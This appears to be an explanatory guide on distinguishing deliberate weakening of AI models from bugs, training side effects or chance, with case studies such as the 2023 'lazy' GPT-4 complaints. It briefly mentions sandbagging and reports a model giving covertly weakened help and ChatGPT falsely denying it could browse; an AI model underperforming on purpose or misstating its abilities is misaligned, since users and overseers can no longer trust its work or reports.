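# How to tell whether an AI model was weakened on purpose or got worse by accident

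## What can make an AI model seem worse

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models, run them in data centres and sell access through apps such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other software send requests. Customers choose a model by name, send it text and read its answer, but they don't get a copy of the model. The companies release new models every few months and adjust existing ones in between, and users often report afterwards that a model has become careless, forgetful or bad at a job it used to do well.

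When a model seems worse, some users suspect that the company weakened it on purpose, which does happen. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a model in June 2026 that gave deliberately weakened help with some kinds of AI development without telling the user. Within days, the company promised to make the limits visible. But the same complaint can also follow from a bug, a side effect of training, an attempt to save computing power, or no change at all, and these look much alike to someone reading a poor answer. Telling them apart starts with knowing what happens between the question and the answer.

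### The path of a request

When a programmer types "fix the failing test" into Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, the tool sends the model that message in a single request with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), descriptions of the tools the model may use, the programmer's notes on the project, the conversation so far and any files in use. If the model asks to open a file or run a test, Claude Code does so and sends back the result (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*).

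The software that does all this is the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and handles its tools, and "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions, but in common use "harness" covers both. Chat apps have a harness too. The developer can change any part of it without changing the model's name in the menu, for example by rewording the system prompt, dropping a tool, or passing on less of the earlier conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 to make its tone more conversational, and the model was still called GPT-5.2 Instant afterward.

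The request next reaches an endpoint, the address at which a provider answers requests for a named model. The provider's software then decides which model will answer, which depends largely on whether the request names a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed release with its own exact name, which traditionally includes a date. An alias is a general name that the developer can point to a different snapshot at any time. Google moves the alias "gemini-flash-latest" to a new model at each release, with two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Models*, the company's catalogue, lists "Chat Latest" for whatever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses. Snapshots and aliases can be hard to tell apart by name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company stopped putting dates in model names starting with the 4.6 generation of Claude, so "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias but "claude-sonnet-4-6"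 is a snapshot.

Consumer apps also route requests between models, so two people who think they are using the same model may be using different ones. As of December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the menu entry "Latest" gives GPT-6.2 to users who have received that update and GPT-6 to users with an older menu. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro is moved automatically to GPT-5.6 at a medium thinking level. Safety classifiers, which are programs that check requests for dangerous subjects, can also block a request or send it to another model. Providers also try new configurations on some users or regions before others. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists this practice among the ordinary reasons why one name can refer to several systems.

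Along with the text, the request includes a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", though few models accept all of them. Lower levels are faster, while higher ones give fuller reasoning but cost more. Hallie explains that in a coding tool the setting also affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks and how far it gets before it returns to the user. In one illustration, the higher setting produced about seven times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from the same prompt.

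Most people never change the thinking-time setting, so they get the developer's default. OpenAI says in its release notes that it periodically adjusts ChatGPT's default thinking time to balance quality and speed. A model can therefore spend less time on the same question in March than it did in February, with no change to its name. A label such as "Extended" doesn't guarantee a fixed thinking time either, since OpenAI tunes each model separately and warns that thinking times are not comparable between models.

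The quality of a model's answers can depend on which machine handles the request. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, including Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's graphics processors, according to a company statement that Willison (2025) quotes. A fault in one of these systems can worsen answers for some users but not others. In the same statement, Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand or the time of day. Hosts that run other companies' models sometimes store them at lower numerical precision, a practice called quantization, which saves memory and computation but can reduce accuracy.

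Outsiders can't easily see how much changes at this stage, but Ristea and Mavroudis found a way to get a rough idea. OpenAI used to attach a code to each API response identifying the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, the two researchers sent the same prompt, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 of these codes. The name with the fewest distinct codes, a dated snapshot from May 2024, returned 37, and a snapshot of GPT-4.1 returned 163. OpenAI has never published exactly what the code covers, and a new code need not mean a worse answer. Still, the result suggests that a dated name doesn't guarantee that everything behind it stays the same. Anthropic says that in its own service the model behind a snapshot name stays fixed, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that selects each word can change. If a customer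 notices odd behaviour on a previously stable name, the company considers an update to one of these components "the most likely cause".

The request finally reaches the weights, the billions of numbers that store what the model learned in training. The model uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. What a user types doesn't change the weights, but the developer can release a revised model under the same name unless that name refers to a fixed snapshot. In 2026, OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT to give more focused answers and kept the name.

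### Capability and behaviour

Developers train a model's weights in two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns from large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company's published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, describes the goal of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values the company has set down for it. A developer can repeat or add to post-training long after the first release.

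A model can stop showing a skill that it still has. In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished between capability and behaviour in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. A capability is something a model can do when prompted in the best way, while behaviour is what it does when prompted in a given way. Suppose a model can solve an equation if it works through the steps, but post-training then teaches it to keep its answers short. It now gives a wrong number, though a user who tells it to write out every step gets the right one. Researchers call such efforts to draw out a model's best performance "elicitation".

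Narayanan and Kapoor argued that pre-training is so slow and expensive that a company never repeats it for the same model, while the cheaper training that follows happens regularly and can bring out skills or suppress them. A model's capabilities should therefore stay roughly constant while its behaviour drifts. This is a sensible starting assumption, but further training can also overwrite a skill, and then rewording the prompt won't bring it back. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the distinction between capability and behaviour is little help to users whose prompts have stopped working, but it matters a good deal for working out what the developer did.

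### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model hasn't changed. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. People may also notice more of a chatbot's limits as they use it more. AI Snake Oil reported that this was the favoured theory among those who doubted the 2023 complaints about GPT-4. For example, a translator might be delighted with a model in the first week, give it harder contracts by the third month, and conclude that it has got worse.

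A service fault is an accidental bug in the serving software or the harness that lowers the quality of a model's output. For example, an update might drop the last page of long documents, so the model's summaries leave out the ending. The model's weights haven't changed, and quality returns once someone fixes the bug.

A training side effect is a loss in the model itself, caused when post-training aimed at one thing damages another. For example, training a model to sound warmer might also make it more reluctant to point out errors in a user's spreadsheet. This is still a side effect if the developer foresaw the damage and accepted it for the sake of the warmth, as long as nobody was aiming at it. OpenAI acknowledged the risk in 2023, in a passage quoted in a thread on its developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. The company wrote that most measures had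 improved in the new version but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", so it let customers stay on an older snapshot.

In a cost-saving cut, the developer deliberately reduces the computing used for each answer to save money or time, without targeting any particular skill. For example, a company short of chips might halve the default thinking time, causing its model to stop checking its own code. A developer can also make such a cut by routing requests to a smaller model or reducing the precision of the weights.

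Capability withholding is also deliberate, but it targets a particular skill by limiting the help users can get from the model in a chosen subject. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons might train its model to be vague about viruses, and a vaccine researcher would suddenly find it useless. A classifier or a line in the system prompt could have much the same effect while leaving the full skill in the weights.

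A model can seem worse for more than one reason at once. For example, a company might cut its thinking time on purpose, but a mistake in the same update might cut it further than intended. A model may also underperform of its own accord, which researchers call sandbagging, but that is a separate question from what its developer did.

### Intended and disclosed

Angry users tend to confuse whether the developer meant to weaken the model with whether it told anyone. Silence is weak evidence of intent, because a company can stay silent about a loss it has not noticed, and it can announce a deliberate restriction on the day of release. All four combinations of intent and disclosure are possible, as these invented cases show.

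| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | A company announces that its model will no longer help with writing malware. | A company halves the thinking time on its cheapest plan and tells nobody. |
| Not intended | A company publishes a notice that a bug cut off long answers for a week. | An update makes a model worse at Polish, and the company has not noticed or does not mention it. |

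Disclosure also comes in degrees, and a publicly documented restriction can still mislead the people it affects. Anthropic intended the Fable 5 limits and described them in the model's 319-page system card, but a user who received a weakened answer had no sign of it at that moment. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a later statement in which the company conceded that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place.

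Intent is the hardest thing for an outsider to establish, so it makes sense to leave it until last. The first question is whether anything changed at all, since chance and rising expectations can produce complaints without a change. The second is where the change occurred, because a fault in the harness and a loss in the weights call for different tests. The third is whether it affects every task or one subject, all users or some, and hard questions more than easy ones. A loss confined to one subject fits withholding better than it fits a cost-saving cut, which should show up wherever extra thinking helps, but a training side effect can be just as narrow. A judgement about intent rests on these three answers and whatever the developer has published.

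## Checking whether the complaints reflect a real change

Complaints can be a good early sign that a model has become worse. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that users had been right to complain about Claude Code that spring. In May, the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, acknowledged that GPT-5.5 had been performing worse for some users, according to AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. Users try a model on more kinds of work than its developer could test, so they may well notice a fault first. When many of them independently describe the same failure in the same product, starting in the same week, an investigator learns where to look and when the trouble began.

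Complaints don't show how often a model fails, though. People rarely post about tasks that went well, and the number of posts also rises when a product gains users or an angry post spreads widely. Complaints can also be partly right. Reports that Codex was doing worse grew around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025, and OpenAI investigated. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the investigation found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. It did find several smaller faults, as well as shifts in behaviour encouraged by new features such as compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep working.

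### The "lazy" GPT-4 of 2023

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI moved GPT-4 from its March snapshot to a June one, and some users complained that it had got worse. OpenAI responded by keeping the March snapshot available until at least the summer of 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. More complaints followed OpenAI's developer event on 6 November, where the company presented GPT-4 Turbo. Users said that ChatGPT now wrote shorter, less detailed code, left tasks unfinished, or refused them.

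Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, tried it informally that month and thought the complaints might be true. According to CIO Dive, he found that the system still knew how to do the tasks but prompted users to do the work themselves. Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* that other users said ChatGPT denied being able to browse the web until they typed "yes you can". Both accounts suggest a change in behaviour more than a lost capability. But not everyone had the same complaint. One Reddit user had asked for three or four sentences and received ten.

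OpenAI replied on 8 December in posts from its ChatGPT account, which Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduced. It wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". It added that perhaps only some prompts gave worse results, and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice such patterns. In another post, it said that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style and readiness to refuse.

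OpenAI's statement that it had not updated the model since 11 November does not rule out a real change. Someone who complained in late November may have been comparing the new version with the one before it, and the new version could have been lazy from its first day. The statement also covered only the model and not, for example, ChatGPT's system prompt.

Some people suspected that OpenAI was saving money. Louise Matsakis pointed out in Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* that a lazier chatbot costs less to run, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer problems in coding tests than the original GPT-4 and often needed a second try. One theory was that OpenAI had distilled the model, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one, and that the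 new model had lost some memorized solutions. The test results support the view that Turbo was weaker at some coding, but they don't show that it got worse after its release. A motive to save money also isn't evidence that OpenAI acted on it.

On 4 February 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an update and wrote that the chatbot "should now be much less lazy". OpenAI thus accepted that something had needed fixing. It never explained what had caused the laziness, how many requests it affected or what the update changed. The remarks about training runs suggest a side effect of training, but OpenAI offered them as a general description of its work, not as a diagnosis.

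### The winter break test

In December 2023, some users proposed that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work at the end of the year. ChatGPT's system prompt includes the date, so the model could in principle respond to it. Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the idea by sending GPT-4 Turbo the same request hundreds of times through the API, asking for code that does a machine-learning task without ready-made libraries. The system prompt gave the month as May for half the requests and December for the rest.

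Willison (2023) reports that Lynch collected 477 answers for each of two dates, one in May and one in December. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, a gap of about 5%. Lynch ran a t-test, a standard check of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. If the date made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur less than once in four million tries.

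Attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reported that someone had reproduced it independently, while CIO Dive wrote that some users had trouble doing so. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a smaller attempt, with 80 answers per month, that gave a p-value (the probability of seeing such a gap by luck alone) of about 0.089, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This is weak evidence against Lynch's result because, judging by the spread of lengths that Lynch's figures imply, a test that small would detect a real gap as large as Lynch's only a little more than half the time.

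DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reported a different objection from Ian Arawjo, a Harvard researcher, who said the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow the bell-shaped curve that a t-test assumes. With 477 answers in each group, this usually matters little unless a few very long answers dominate the average. Matei Zaharia, a Berkeley computer scientist, told CIO Dive that December text in the training data might be less detailed, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

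Even if the date has an effect, it can't explain the complaints. They were already common in November, and few people would notice that an answer was 5% shorter, let alone mistake it for a refusal.

Lynch also measured length, not quality. A program can lose 200 characters because the model left out comments, chose shorter variable names or skipped a necessary step, and only the skipped step makes the program worse. A better test of laziness would run every program and count how many do the whole job. It could also count answers containing a placeholder such as "add your code here", which is much closer to what users were complaining about.

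### How an unchanged model draws complaints

Suppose a million people each give a model five tasks, and the model succeeds at 80% of tasks every week. The chance that one person sees five failures is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so about 320 people see the model fail every task. Another 57,600 see three or four failures. Even if only the 320 post about it, they can fill a forum with truthful accounts of a model failing every task, although the model hasn't changed and forum readers don't see the tasks that went well.

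This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to fail for every user. In practice, some people give it harder tasks, which makes long runs of failure more common. If the model always succeeds for half the users and succeeds 60% of the time for the rest, its average is still 80%, but it fails all five tasks for 5,120 people.

Luck can also make a model seem to decline. Under the original assumptions, about 328,000 of the million people see five successes in their first week. That luck doesn't affect their second week, when two-thirds of them do worse and about 19,000 see most of their tasks fail. Statisticians call this return to the average "regression to the mean". People who had a bad first week tend to see an improvement, but they have no reason to complain, and some will have stopped using the model by then.

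Users' expectations also rise. Nagpaul found Reddit users arguing over whether older versions of ChatGPT had really been better or had only seemed better because a new product was exciting. A programmer who took part in a study by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People who rely on a tool this much may take its successes for granted and notice mostly its failures.

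The work can also get harder. Some of METR's programmers said they attempted different kinds of tasks once they had AI agents. Coding projects also grow, so a model that had 500 lines to work through in March may have 20,000 in June. The owner may then get a worse result from the same sort of request.

Finally, people influence one another. Someone who has just read that a model is lazy may see laziness in a short answer that would have seemed fine the day before. A shared thread can also make unrelated problems look like one. In *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that GPT-5.5 ignored instructions even at its highest reasoning setting. Someone replied to ask which GPT-5 model the thread was about, since the menu offered five, and at least one participant had noticed no drop.

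### How well people judge AI from experience

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR tested whether people can tell how much an AI tool helps them. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most of them used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

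The programmers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, in work they had just done themselves. This is only indirect evidence about complaints, since METR asked how much time AI had saved and not whether the model had changed. The programmers also overrated the tool, so their mistake doesn't show that people tend to imagine declines. But someone who says a model was better in March is comparing today's work with a memory of different tasks, which seems harder than the judgement METR's programmers got wrong.

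METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out a slowdown. METR considers the results unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people. It believes AI's real benefit was probably larger than it estimated. Random assignment can't correct for tasks that people never submit, and forum posts involve no random assignment.

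People's judgement still has some value, however. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial saving. The programmers had some idea of where AI would help, but the size of the benefit is harder to judge. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Similarly, complaints about a model are probably useful for choosing which tasks to test but a poor guide to how much worse the model has become.

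### The GPT-6 Astra complaints

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the world's most intelligent model. Within days, much of the online praise had turned to complaints, according to *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a 15 September article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. Chinese-language users seemed to be affected most, and many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. Users elsewhere often couldn't connect at all. The outlet mainly blamed a shortage of computing power but mentioned deliberate limits as another possibility. OpenAI updated its ChatGPT and Codex software on 15 September, and some users said the update helped a little.

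The evidence behind these complaints was thin. It consisted of forum posts, a few stock test questions (such as asking for a picture of a cormorant on a bicycle) and a web page that was supposed to reveal which model had answered. The page supplied three random challenges, and users put them to Astra and pasted the answers back. Each model tends to favour certain numbers when asked for random ones, so an unusual pattern might mean that a different model had replied. The outlet warned that the page worked only for GPT models, but it didn't give the page's error rate or any count of results. It also didn't compare Astra's answers at launch with later answers to the same questions. The outlet claimed in its headline that OpenAI had started to fix the problem, but it quoted no such statement from the company and based the claim on the software update.

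Even if the page correctly identified a weaker model, this wouldn't show why that model had answered. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and subscribers would get it over the following days. OpenAI changed the Codex harness at the same time, and Latent Space lists an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long task. Some users may have been talking to an older model because they didn't have Astra yet or had used up their allowance. Others may have run into a fault in the new software. A cut to save computing power is also possible. The evidence that accompanied the complaints isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

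### Turning a complaint into a test

*GPT-5.4 in Codex Feels Degraded*, another thread on OpenAI's developer forum, opens with a user who calls the model "dumb as a rock" and accuses OpenAI of degrading it, but gives no example. The replies ask for concrete failures and the kind of task involved. To be useful to an investigator, a complaint should include:

- the date, time and time zone of the failure, and when the same request last worked
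- the product and its version, the user's country and subscription plan, the model name on the screen and the reasoning effort setting
- the exact request, with any files, custom instructions and earlier conversation that went with it
- the complete output, saved as text
- the number of attempts, including the successful ones.

The next step is to run the request again under the same conditions. For a coding task, this means restoring the project to the state it was in on the day of the failure. The investigator should start a new conversation each time and turn off any memory feature. If the fault appeared only in a long conversation, the test has to include that conversation. The investigator should also decide in advance what counts as success, such as a program passing its tests or a summary mentioning every chapter. Ten attempts are a reasonable start, since a single good or bad answer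 may be luck.

If a request that failed once succeeds eight times out of ten when repeated, the original failure may have been one of the occasional bad answers the model has always given. If it fails every time, the failure is real, but the model may always have failed at that task. Only a record from before the supposed decline can show a change. People who accuse a developer of sabotage, as some did in November 2026, need such a record too.

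A blind comparison with saved answers can keep expectations and other people's opinions from influencing the judge. Suppose a translator has saved 20 requests and their answers from March. In June, the translator sends the same requests with the same settings and keeps the first answer to each. A colleague removes the dates and model names, puts each pair of answers in random order, and records which answer is which. The translator picks the better translation in each pair, using criteria written down beforehand, and sees the colleague's record only after judging every pair. If the model hasn't changed, the March answer should win about ten times. It would win 15 or more times by chance in about 2% of such 20-pair tests, and 12 or more times in about 25%.

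Even a blind comparison can mislead if the requests are chosen badly. Someone who saved only the best answers in March will probably find June's worse even if the model hasn't changed, because the best answers were partly luck. It's safer to use every request from one ordinary week, or a random selection. To prepare for checking a future complaint, users can save a couple of dozen routine requests and answers while they have no complaints.

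Style can also reveal which version wrote an answer. If the June translations all have a new kind of heading, the judge will soon be able to pick them out. To check for this, the judge can also guess which answer in each pair is newer. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the comparison wasn't blind. The colleague can then remove the headings and give the pairs to someone who hasn't seen them.

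## Comparing two versions under the same conditions

Saved answers show only how the old version handled a few requests. If the developer still offers that version, an investigator can send new requests to both versions and compare the answers. Three computer scientists did this with GPT-4 in the summer of 2023, when many users were complaining about it. Journalists asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, critics argued that the test itself caused much of the apparent decline, and the researchers revised their work. The dispute is still useful for designing a fair comparison.

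### The 2023 study

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with the June snapshots. They used OpenAI's API, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, to a low 0.1. The first version of the paper covered maths problems, sensitive questions, programming and visual puzzles.

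For the maths task, the researchers asked whether each of 500 different numbers, such as 17077, was prime, meaning that no whole number divides it except 1 and itself. The prompt told the model to think step by step and then answer yes or no. The abstract of the first version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* reported that GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%, according to Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...*. Confino wrote as if the researchers had asked only about 17077, many times over.

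The programming task used 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises. The prompt asked for only the code, and the researchers sent each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge. The share of answers that ran successfully fell from 52% to 10% for GPT-4 and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5.

### The criticism

All 500 numbers in the maths test were prime, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. A model that always answers "yes" gets full marks on such a test, and one that always answers "no" gets zero, though neither can tell a prime from any other number. In general, the score on a yes-or-no test like this one is

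accuracy = (share of primes × accuracy on primes) + (share of composites × accuracy on composites),

where composites are numbers that do have other divisors. With no composites in the test, the second half of the formula disappears, and so does any penalty for answering "yes" to everything.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always called a number prime and the June version nearly always called it composite, while GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed. The March version's written reasoning didn't change their view, because the model listed the divisors to check and then wrote that none worked, without doing the divisions. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get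 Worse over Time*, that the later training might have happened to include fewer primes and more composites.

The programming result had a simpler cause. The June version put three backquotes before and after its code. Many chat apps use these marks to display code in a separate box, but LeetCode's judge can't run a program with them around it, so it rejected the answer even if the program was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the researchers had not checked whether the code solved the problem.

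### The revision

Chen and colleagues expanded the study to eight tasks and added 500 composites to the prime test. On the revised test, where guessing would score about 50%, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor also found.

The two tests still disagree about the March version, since a model that almost always guesses "prime" can't score 84% on a balanced test. The choice of composites probably explains much of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. If the March version again got 97.6% of the primes right, an overall score of 84% means it got about 70% of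 the composites right. It could have done nearly as well by calling every number that ends in an even digit or a 5 composite and the rest prime. The researchers also examined eight of its answers by hand. It was right about five primes and about 16450 and 9175, but wrong about 4323, the only composite of the eight that can't be identified by its last digit. These answers fit this explanation, but eight are too few to confirm it.

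The revision makes a stronger case that GPT-4's behaviour had changed. The researchers repeated the maths tests without the instruction to think step by step, and they regraded the code after removing the text around it. They also added a second maths task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

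| GPT-4's score | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers, without the step-by-step instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Prime numbers, with the instruction | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, without the instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Happy numbers, with the instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code, exactly as the model wrote it | 52% | 10% |
| Code, after removing the surrounding text | 52% | 70% |

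Without the instruction, the two versions were fairly close on both maths tasks. The instruction helped the March version a great deal and the June version hardly at all, because the June version mostly didn't follow it. Its average answer to a prime-number question was about 4 characters long, compared with 638 in March. The happy-number result is harder to explain by a change of default guess, since the right answer varies from question to question and the March version usually found it. But the researchers didn't look for another prompt that would make the June version write out its steps, so the study doesn't show whether that version had lost the skill or had only stopped using it.

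The June version's code was better than the March version's once the backquotes were removed, but it solved only nine more of the 50 problems. Formatting also made one of GPT-4's improvements look larger than it was. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, but in at least one case the March version had found the right answer and written it in a form that the search software couldn't read.

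Chen and colleagues still counted the formatting change as a problem, and it was a problem for many customers. A company might feed the model's code straight into another program, which would stop working when the backquotes appeared. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that the alias "gpt-4" would move to the June version automatically on 27 June, so software that used the alias could break even if its owner had changed nothing. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become less capable but objected to undocumented changes to a model that working software depended on. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Zaharia confirmed that the researchers were not accusing OpenAI of weakening the model on purpose.

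### Fixing the conditions

A good comparison changes only the model. Before sending the first request, the investigator should write down all other settings and check that they are the same for both versions.

| Setting | What can go wrong if it isn't fixed |
|---|---|
| Exact snapshot names | The developer moves an alias during the test, and both sets of answers come from the same model. |
| Harness, system prompt and tools | One version gets a better search tool and seems more knowledgeable. |
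| Reasoning effort | One version thinks longer by default and seems more skilful. |
| Token limit | The version that reasons at greater length runs out of room before it answers. |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | One version's answers vary more, and the extra mistakes look like a loss of skill. |
| Provider and hardware | A host's bug or a shortage of memory lowers one version's score. |
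| Hours of testing | An overloaded service affects one version's run and not the other's. |

The harness can affect a model's score more than the update under investigation does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on a well-known set of software repair tasks by up to 11%, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. Someone who tests the old version in last year's coding tool and the new version in this year's is therefore comparing two products, which is fair only if the complaint is about the product as a whole.

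Two versions set to "high" reasoning effort may still do different amounts of reasoning, and the setting may not even reach the model. Epoch AI found that one host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the effort setting for one of OpenAI's open models when requests came through a reseller, so all three levels scored the same. The investigator should record how many tokens each answer uses and, if money allows, test more than one effort level. In the 2023 study, the June version of GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote such long reasoning about happy numbers that it hit the token limit without giving an answer.

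For tasks in which a model runs programs, the test machine can also affect the results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with one Claude model, one harness and six levels of computing resources. The model solved 6 percentage points more tasks with unlimited resources than under the strictest limits. Anthropic had also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, though it had not measured this properly. It's best to send each task to the old version and then immediately to the new one, and to repeat the test at several times of day. Temporary problems with the service should then affect both versions about equally.

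### Choosing and grading the tasks

Both versions need to be tested on exactly the same tasks. In April 2026, the operators of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed" because its accuracy had fallen 15 points in a week. BeInCrypto reported that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft replied that the first test had used six tasks and the second had used 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%.

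The test set also needs a balance of right answers, so that a change in how the model guesses isn't mistaken for a change in skill. Yes and no should each be correct about equally often, as should A, B, C and D in multiple-choice questions. Balance isn't enough if one group is much easier, as with the composites, so the investigator should also report each group's score separately and split hard cases from easy ones. It also helps to rescale scores so that guessing counts as zero, as Epoch AI does when it combines benchmarks. On that scale, GPT-4's revised prime-number scores are 68% in March and 2% in June.

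Each answer should get one mark for content and another for format. An investigator who gives only a single mark might report that a model can no longer program when it has only started adding backquotes to its code. Even the revised 2023 study has a result like this. It found that GPT-4 followed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets, but it failed because it began its answers with a capital letter. That change would break software that accepts only lower-case answers, but a person reading them would hardly notice.

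Refusals also need their own category. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when the testing firm passed its refusals to an older Claude model, and 55.56% when the firm counted refusals as failures. Either figure may be useful, but scoring the old version one way and the new version the other will show a difference even if the model hasn't changed. The simplest remedy is to count correct, wrong, refused and unreadable answers separately, along with requests that failed for technical reasons.

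The same grader should mark both sets of answers without knowing which version wrote them. If the grader is an AI model, it should be a fixed snapshot too, because updating it could make the new version seem harsher, sloppier or better than it is. A person should check a sample of its marks.

### Shared prompts and best prompts

People adapt their prompts to the model they use. A lawyer who has spent a year refining instructions for one version will have kept the phrases that worked with it. If the next version responds better to different phrases, a test with the old instructions will favour the old version. Testing both versions with instructions the developer published for the new one creates the opposite bias.

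*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI evaluators, recommends grading both versions the same way but lets the prompts depend on what the comparison is meant to measure. Giving both versions the same prompt shows how the change affects a customer who keeps using that prompt. To measure what each version can do, the investigator has to look for a prompt that suits it. When someone suspects a developer of weakening a model, it makes sense to run both tests.

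Suppose the old version solves 80% of a set of tasks with the shared prompt and the new one solves 60%. If they score 82% and 81% with prompts chosen separately for each version, the new version can still do the work but needs different instructions. If they score 82% and 62%, the loss is more serious, though a prompt that nobody tried might still recover the skill.

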